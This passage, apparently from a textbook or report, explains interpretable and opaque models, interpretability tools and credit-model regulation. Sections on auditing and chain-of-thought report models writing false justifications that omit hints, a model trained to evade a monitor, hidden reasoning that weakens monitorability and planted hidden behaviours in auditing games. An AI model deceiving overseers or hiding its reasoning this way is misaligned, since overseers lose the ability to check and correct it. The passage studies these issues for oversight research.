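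| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models did as well as the opaque ones, or nearly as well. The table includes no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, and the additive model with pairs beat it by a similar amount.

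Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and a clinician could see this in the graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which looked suspicious for the same reason. The rule learner of the 1990s had missed the chest-pain pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, says that the old network had probably learned that pattern without anyone noticing. Training a readable model alongside an opaque one can therefore expose some of the opaque model's faults, but not all of them.

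A clinician can repair the model by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The height of the new curve has to come from medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would work less well, because the model could still learn part of the effect from related columns such as wheezing. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the original model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients die under the care they usually get.

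The graphs also showed a flat heart-rate curve between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The team found no patients recorded in that range, because whoever entered the data had recorded normal heart rates as 0. The team could not tell whether the jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 came from retirement, from doctors treating the very old differently, or from overfitting. People can see what a readable model computes, but they still have to find out why the data look that way.

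### Where classical models stop being readable

The hospital-return model had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. A clinician who spent one minute on each term's graph would need 74 hours to look at them all. Caruana and colleagues therefore explained the model one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each added to that patient's z.

For a patient with a 93% risk, the four largest terms were all counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three months. Together they added 1.11 to z, which triples the odds. But a stay last month counts in all four columns, so training divided the effect among the curves partly arbitrarily, as it did with the balance that the lender listed twice. The six largest terms also accounted for only about 30% of the difference between this patient's z and the average.

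Boosted trees become hard to read when each tree tests several features. If each tree tests only one, the model stays readable however many trees it has, because the trees for each feature add up to a single curve. When each tree tests three features, the model can contain a separate pattern for any combination of three, and 46 features form 15,180 such combinations. With 1,000 trees, one prediction depends on 3,000 tests. Engineered columns can make even a linear model unreadable, as the 327,680 numbers in the Fisher vector pipeline did.

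### Shapley values

Practitioners often explain opaque models with Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one customer and its average prediction.

Suppose the average prediction is a 3% risk of default, and one applicant with a high balance and a short credit history gets 12%. If the explainer knows only the applicant's balance and averages over possible histories, the prediction is 5%. If it knows only the history, the prediction is 4%. The Shapley value of a feature is the change it makes when it becomes known, averaged over the two possible orders:

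balance: ½ × [(5 − 3) + (12 − 4)] = 5 points

history: ½ × [(4 − 3) + (12 − 5)] = 4 points

The values always add up to the full difference, here 9 points. Ten features can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so software samples the orders or, for tree models, uses shortcuts.

In this example, balance alone adds 2 points and history alone adds 1. The other 6 points come from the combination, and the method splits them equally between balance and history. A model with no interaction, in which balance always adds 5 points and history always adds 4, would produce the same explanation for this applicant, so a reader can't tell from the two values how the model's output would change if the applicant paid off the balance.

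The values also depend on how the explainer fills in unknown features. Suppose a model predicts 5% for customers with high balances and 1% for those with low ones, and ignores student status. Half of the customers are students, all of whom have high balances, and everyone else has a low balance. The average prediction is 3%, so a student's prediction is 2 points above average. One method fills in an unknown feature with the value from a random customer, and it attributes both points to balance and none to student status. Another method draws only from customers who share the known features. Knowing that someone is a student then reveals their balance, so this method attributes 1 point to each feature.

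Both calculations are correct. The first describes the formula accurately but tests it on customers who do not exist, such as students with low balances. The second assigns importance to a feature the formula never uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data. The first method may fail the second condition here.

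Shapley values might have helped a doctor spot the asthma problem even in a network, by showing that asthma lowered an asthmatic patient's predicted risk. But the doctor would have had to look at such a patient, and the value alone would not have shown that intensive care was the cause.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to build readable models instead. She argued that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A judge or doctor who relies on the explanation does not know where it fails. She also denied that readable models are usually less accurate when the data are tables with meaningful columns. If many different models fit such data about equally well, some of them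 are likely to be simple. On this view, a developer who wants to use an opaque model for a serious decision should first show that no readable model does as well.

Much of the dispute is about how much accuracy a readable model gives up. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the difference was negligible. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model on 25 clinical measurements from an international trial of stroke treatment and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. For predicting death, logistic regression and an additive model with pairwise interactions both had an AUC of 0.794, boosted trees 0.792 and a neural network 0.789. People had helped the logistic regression by choosing two interactions to include and adding curves for three of the measurements.

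Other evidence favours the opaque models. The gap of 0.09 on one of the 1990s pneumonia datasets was large, although an additive model might have closed much of it. Pretrained networks now lead the benchmarks on small tables, though the advantage in any one case may be small. For photographs and text, nobody has found a short list of readable features that performs nearly as well as a deep network. Even where a table needs little depth, the model may still be unreadable. Cannistraci and Vogt could replace all but one of the main layers of TabPFN-3 with a linear function and lose a median of at most 0.007 in AUC, but the resulting network still had millions of weights.

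Rudin's critics can reply that if an opaque model is more accurate, refusing to use it also harms people. A readable model can mislead too. The sign of the student coefficient, for example, changed with the list of features. In a 2021 article on health care, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues shared Rudin's doubts about explanations but concluded that doctors should trust thorough testing. Rudin's case is strongest for tables such as the lender's, where a developer can try an additive model in an afternoon and measure any loss of accuracy.

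### Auditing a model by asking it questions

Liu and Yang also tested whether an auditor needs to see inside a model. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of their stroke models. Some copies predicted too little risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a risk factor, and some had a sudden step in risk at a meaningless cut-off. They mixed these with the eight clean models and had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit each one three times. It could submit any imaginary patients and see the predictions, but not the formula.

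GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and almost always listed it first. A short program written to find these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed amounted to a wrong sign on one coefficient of a logistic regression, which is easy to see in the formula.

The audits also produced 1,089 complaints that the researchers could check, and 60% of them failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed complaints described real but small irregularities, while 15% of the 1,089 had no basis that the researchers could find in the model. The audits produced more complaints about clean models than about flawed ones. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result does not show how well the method finds unexpected kinds of fault. Still, questions alone can reveal a great deal about models with a few dozen inputs and one output.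 A language model accepts any text, so nobody can cover its inputs in the same way.

### Probes and superposition

To read a network, researchers usually begin with h, the list of values that one layer computes for an input. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from h. If a probe on the pneumonia network's last hidden layer could identify the hospital, the layer would contain that information, but the diagnosis might not depend on it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction between what a researcher can predict from a network and what the network uses in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

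Looking at single hidden units often fails, because a network can store more features than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. Two units can hold three features if each has its own direction:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's values are the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each value by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only A is active, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, which ReLU turns into 0. If A and B are both active, the values are (0.5, 0.87), and the results after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which still show which features are active. If all three are active, the directions cancel, so the values are 0 and no feature can be read. The scheme works when few features are active at once, which is plausible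 for text, since most sentences have nothing to do with most subjects. The first unit changes with all three features, so a researcher who watched it alone would find no single meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a second network, trained on the values h that the first one produces for a large collection of text. It converts h into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild h from it:

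ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the entry of z says how active it is. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The second term makes most entries of z zero, so that a few features account for each input. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names the feature. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the idea of superposition, which researchers had first confirmed in a toy model. Researchers found the "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with this method.

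The features depend partly on the researcher's choices. Greenspan and colleagues describe how a feature for "scientist" splits into separate features for Einstein and Turing when the list z is longer. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a specialised feature may also take over cases from a general one, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent. An overseer who monitors a "deception" feature could therefore miss deception that a different feature represents.

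Researchers often test a feature by editing it and observing the output, but even a successful edit can mislead them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for Mount Sinai images and 0 for NIH images, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for every image, but changing it would change the diagnosis. A Mount Sinai image therefore has values (1, 0), and an NIH image has values (0, 0). A researcher copies only the part of the Mount Sinai values that lies along the diagonal between the units into the NIH image, which changes its values to (0.5, 0.5). The diagnosis changes, so the researcher concludes that the network uses the hospital. But the network never does so on real images, because the second unit stays at 0 unless someone edits it.

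Several results have cast doubt on whether the features are as meaningful as they look. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the pattern of activity was fixed at random values.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
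| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The trained versions were hardly better, so a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of ways to make a language model answer in a chosen language. An autoencoder scored 42.3, while a simpler method, based on the difference between the network's average activity in two languages, scored 84.5, although the two methods worked on different layers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind announced negative results on practical tasks and a lower priority for this research.

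### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features does not explain how one leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to supply the connections for a single input. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for parts of the original network. They then draw a graph from the input through the active features to the output. The strength of each connection is

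contribution = activity of the source feature × weight from source to target

Suppose a language model reads a loan application, and a feature for "missed payment" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards a feature for "refuse". It then contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to "refuse". If the other connections contribute 0.3, the graph implies that "refuse" would fall from 1.5 to 0.3 without the missed payment.

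That prediction is about the replacement model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, notes that a graph can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the original network. Its team therefore switched features off in the original network and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. An auditor should expect this check for any circuit. Even a correct graph explains only one output, and the network may work differently the next time it is run.

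### Do the tools help an auditor?

The best evidence for these tools comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a language model had learned to tailor its answers to the systems that scored them. Their methods included using sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and questioning the model.

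Later games had weaker results. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent looked for hidden behaviours in many models. Tools that read the inside of the model raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents. On another group of models, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best tools that only questioned the model did better than any tool that read its inside.

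Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a tougher test by using behaviour that nobody had planted. Their program ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, looked for surprising answers, and searched for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short piece of code. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", though they did not work as a maximum and minimum. When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

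The team built a test from thousands of such experiments. A second AI agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the shift was at most 15. The agent could also use one of three tools that read the model's inner activity, including a sparse autoencoder.

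None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same for two models under study and for agents from three companies, and it didn't change after another AI system searched overnight for better settings. The tools usually reported both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For prompt edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of one tool's outputs identified the relevant part of the prompt as the cause.

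The team attributes the earlier successes to narrow fine-tuning, which leaves something conspicuous inside a model, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can look for whatever does not belong. Natural behaviour is usually a response to something in the conversation, so nothing stands out. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that success on planted flaws is weak evidence about real ones. The test was also limited, because the agent could read the network's activity but not alter it, which excluded some of the strongest methods, and because every cause was one that someone could find by editing the prompt. The tools may do better on questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested, but nobody can easily check their answers to such questions.

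Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict their own reactions to an edit. The models' predictions improved, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted those reactions just as well. The researchers found no sign that a model has special knowledge of its own workings, so an overseer has no reason yet to trust a model's account of itself more than an informed outsider's.

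### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can do part of its reasoning on a hard problem in the text. An overseer can read this text without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, because a model that plans to misbehave may write the plan down, but warned that this kind of monitoring was imperfect and might not remain possible.

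A model's written reasoning can be valuable in an audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in medical models and had an AI agent look for them. The more often a model's reasoning mentioned its bias, the more often the agent found it just by questioning the model, with a correlation of 0.79.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following wrong hints, the models often wrote false justifications. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned,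 and that by other measures, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful were faithful for some models.

Persuasive text can also mislead the reader. Exame reports on a British security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another OpenAI model's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the model missed more with the reasoning, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

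The lender can check a written reason without settling these questions. If a language model refuses an application and gives a short credit history as the reason, the lender can lengthen the history, change nothing else and run the application 30 more times. If the model still refuses as often as before, the stated reason did not decide the case.

### The decline of written reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, however, the institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make systems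 monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of them is the need to write things down. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining, measured by a lower loss in predicting text, also lets models reason more without writing. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its reasoning may not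 do so. But because lowering the loss is the purpose of pretraining, developers cannot easily avoid the increase in unwritten reasoning without giving up progress.

Developers may be able to recover some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its final output. Bakker and Anwar tested this stage on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In one model, the reasoning had become less useful because earlier training had taught the model to evade a monitor. The reward does not require labels for good and bad reasoning, so it does not directly train the model to fool a particular monitor. It also does not guarantee honesty, because text can help a reader predict an answer and still omit the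 motive behind it.

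## How audits and laws treat the two kinds of model

Rerunning a refused application 30 times is easy, but the rules determine whether a bank has to run any such test. Suppose the lender is part of a US bank with more than $30 billion in assets. For credit cards, it uses the scorecard, which gives 25 points for a balance above $2,000 and 10 for a short credit history, and it refuses anyone who scores more than 30. For larger loans, a language model rented from a vendor reads each application and the attached documents, summarises them and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer then decides. An auditor opens a file on each model.

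### What US bank guidance covers

From 2011, American banks checked their models against a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Adding the scorecard's 25 and 10 points is simple arithmetic, but the points came from a statistical fit, so the scorecard probably counts as a model. A list of points that a loan officer made up from experience probably would not count as one.

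SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions. The regulators excluded them because both are new and changing rapidly. Other AI models stay in scope, including boosted trees and deep networks that score card transactions for fraud. The scope therefore depends more on whether a model's outputs are narrow or open-ended than on whether it uses classical or deep learning. The guidance seems to cover tabular foundation models, which resemble language models internally but return only a category or a number. However, SR 26-2 does not define "generative", so its scope is open to argument.

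The guidance is not enforceable. A bank will not receive supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks above $30 billion. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models at the same time, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the change to national banks.

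### The scorecard's file

SR 26-2 divides model validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Conceptual soundness concerns how the developer designed and built the model. The scorecard's purpose is to estimate which card applicants will default. To check the data, the auditor can compare a sample of the 10,000 rows with the bank's repayment records and find out how late a payment had to be before the lender recorded a default. To review the design, the auditor can ask why the lender drew the line at a balance of $2,000, and whether a short credit history might stand in for something else, such as youth.

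The auditor can also reproduce the fit. Suppose logistic regression gave a coefficient of 1.24 for a high balance and 0.51 for a short history, and the lender set one point equal to 0.05. Dividing each coefficient by 0.05 gives 24.8 and 10.2, which round to 25 and 10 points. Because the training problem has a single best solution, an auditor with the table and the settings should get the same points, and a different result would mean the file is incomplete or wrong.

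If the bank replaced the scorecard with boosted trees, the auditor would have much less theory to examine. The regulators accept that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the theoretical construction. An auditor could compute Shapley values for the trees, run the old scorecard beside them, and study the customers whom only one model refuses. This evidence is useful but weaker than a readable formula, since both models were trained on the same table and may share its faults. SR 26-2 sets no standard for how much of this evidence makes up for the missing theory, so two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the trees pass.

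Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened later. If the lender accepted 1,000 customers with a predicted risk of 3%, it should expect about 30 defaults, and the number would usually fall between 19 and 41 by chance. If there are 45 defaults, the auditor should suspect the model. But the lender sees outcomes only for customers it accepted, so even with a simple model, repayment records can't reveal whether the scorecard refuses many people who would have repaid. The lender could find out by accepting a small random group of applicants whom the scorecard would refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

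The scorecard's points stay fixed, but the lender still has to monitor it because the applicants and the economy change. After several years of inflation, a $2,000 balance is a smaller debt in real terms than it was when the lender built the scorecard. More applicants will then get the 25 points, and those points may no longer indicate the same risk. Each month, the lender can count the applicants on each side of the $2,000 line and refit the scorecard when the counts have moved too far.

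How well these checks work depends on who does them. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected.

### The language model's file

SR 26-2 does not apply to the language model, so the auditor needs other guidance. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. It has sixteen components, most of which describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements and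 that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four tiers, based on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, and how well anyone can explain it. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC gives AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second-highest tier and real-time credit decisions as an example of the highest. The bank's language model would move up a tier if the bank let it decide without the loan officer, even though the model itself would be the same.

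The language model's purpose takes more work to write down than the scorecard's. "Helps with lending" describes a capability and gives the auditor nothing to test. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state the limits in testable terms. The file could specify that this model may recommend approval, refusal or referral, may read only the attached documents, and may not quote an interest rate. The auditor can then search the logs for interest rates. The OCC adds that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the output looks reasonable. That makes sense for a model that can produce any text, because a bank that waits for visible harm may not notice that loan officers have started using the model to write to customers.

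The auditor can read the bank's instructions to the model, the documents it received and its answers, but not the text on which the vendor trained it. SR 26-2 similarly notes that banks may not receive the code, data or methodology for the vendor models in its scope, but still recommends that they learn about a model's design, development data and performance. With a language model, nobody could read the whole training corpus even with full access. No theory explains why this network should judge loan applications well, and the tools for reading its internal activity have a poor record of finding the causes of natural behaviour. The auditor therefore has to rely on tests of what the model does.

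The auditor also cannot repeat the training, which only the vendor could afford and which might produce a different model anyway. Instead, the auditor can run the same application through the model repeatedly. If the model recommends refusal in 18 of 30 runs, the recommendation on file was partly luck, and the loan officer should have known that. This test still requires good records. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the framework's considerations. Here that would mean the exact instructions, the documents, the version of the model, its settings, the output and the officer's decision.

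The bank can count the outcomes of the recommendations, as it can with the scorecard, but the summaries have no such outcomes, so somebody has to compare them with the documents. If the auditor reads 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no invented figures, the error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the bank produces 50,000 summaries a year, almost 500 could still contain invented figures. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 summaries and find no errors. A second language model could read more of them, but it might miss the same errors.

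The two files differ most on changes after release. The scorecard stays the same until the lender edits it, while a vendor can replace the language model overnight. Steptoe notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes through updates, new instructions or changes by third parties. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation to how fast a model changes. The bank could keep 500 past applications as a fixed test, run them after every update, and have an officer examine each recommendation that changed. This works only if the vendor announces its updates, so the contract would need to require notice. The regulators also plan to relax their advice on vendors. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the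 proposed text would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical, and it too would be unenforceable.

Regulators may set more specific expectations. In its April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, but examiners had begun to ask banks how they used AI in areas such as lending. The FDIC later published a request that mentions agentic AI and frontier models, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. By October, regulators were asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions and shut the agents down, sources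 told Reuters, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The duty to give reasons is binding, unlike the guidance on models, and applies whatever kind of model the lender uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

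The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It also accepts two methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's result on each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who only just passed.

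The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, even when the model is as easy to read as the lender's tiny scorecard. Suppose an applicant has a high balance and a short history, and so scores 35. If 20% of all applicants have a high balance and 30% have a short history, the averages are 5 points for balance and 3 for history. The applicant is 20 points worse than average on balance and 7 points worse on history, so balance is the main reason. But the applicants who only just pass have 25 points, all for a high balance. Compared with them, the applicant is no worse on balance and 10 points worse on history, so the short history is the reason. The commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason and suggests giving no more than four, so a careful lender would give both.

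A lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but it must disclose the factor, even one such as "age of automobile" that seems to the applicant to have nothing to do with repaying a loan. The stated reasons must be accurate, which is difficult to ensure with a language model because the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that officer actually reviewed. But an officer who accepts every recommendation without reading the documents adds no reasons, so the decision still rests on whatever produced the model's recommendation.

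A case in ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how exact a lender's stated reason for refusing credit has to be. A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and steady income because it could not determine that the income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as the reason, since neither was the real one. A language model asked to explain the refusal might easily give either one, because both sound plausible.

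In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars on how this duty applies to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) list the withdrawn documents, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. Regulation B still requires specific reasons and has no exception for models that nobody can explain.

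According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a rule published in April 2026 also removed liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The CFPB still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for race or sex if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour a group. This test of intention suits designed features better than learned ones. A loan officer who added a postcode column did so for a reason, but nobody intended a hidden unit to track race through a combination of other columns. Lenders now have less legal reason to compare refusal rates between groups, though they still need that comparison to detect such a proxy.

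States can require more. From January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to tell customers when AI affects a decision about them, show them the data it used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This is practical for both of the bank's models, because the bank can show a customer the data without knowing how the model used it.

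### The European ruling on credit decisions

European law requires more explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it.

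The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

This standard favours classical models less than one might expect. A lender that sent a refused applicant only the formula behind its scorecard, with both coefficients, would have disclosed the whole model and could still fall short. But the formula makes the required explanation easy to work out. The applicant with 35 points would have passed with a balance of $2,000 or less, or with a longer credit history. For boosted trees, a program can search for such changes. For the language model, the bank has to alter the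 application and run it many times, and it may find only that a longer history would have lowered the rate of refusal from 90% to 40%.

Companies sometimes refuse to explain a score by claiming that the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, they must then give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a loan officer makes the actual decision. In an earlier case, however, the court had held that producing a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

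### How the EU AI Act draws its lines

Most of the EU's AI Act of 2024 concerns AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The same scorecard, with the same 25 and 10 points, could therefore fall outside the act if a loan officer chose the points, and inside it if the points were learned from data.

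It is not certain that a fitted scorecard counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, place several simple methods outside the definition, such as predicting a share price from its past average. The guidelines also mention linear and logistic regression in a passage on methods for mathematical optimisation, but they list supervised learning in general as a technique that makes a system AI. A bank could cite the regression passage to argue that its scorecard is exempt. But the act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and logistic regression has long been a standard way to do it, so exempting it would remove many of the systems that this part of the act seems meant to cover.

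The act then sorts systems that count as AI by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. These duties are the same for boosted trees and deep networks, though developers of boosted trees will usually find them easier to meet. Detecting financial fraud is an explicit exception, so a bank could use the same type of network for credit scoring and fraud detection and have high-risk duties only for credit scoring.

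These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws start on 2 August 2028.

For general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, the act regulates the model itself and places the duties on its developer. These duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer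 must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The small language model described earlier, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, needed about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines also use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but only if it can generate language, images or video. A tabular foundation model would therefore not qualify, however much computing its developer used.

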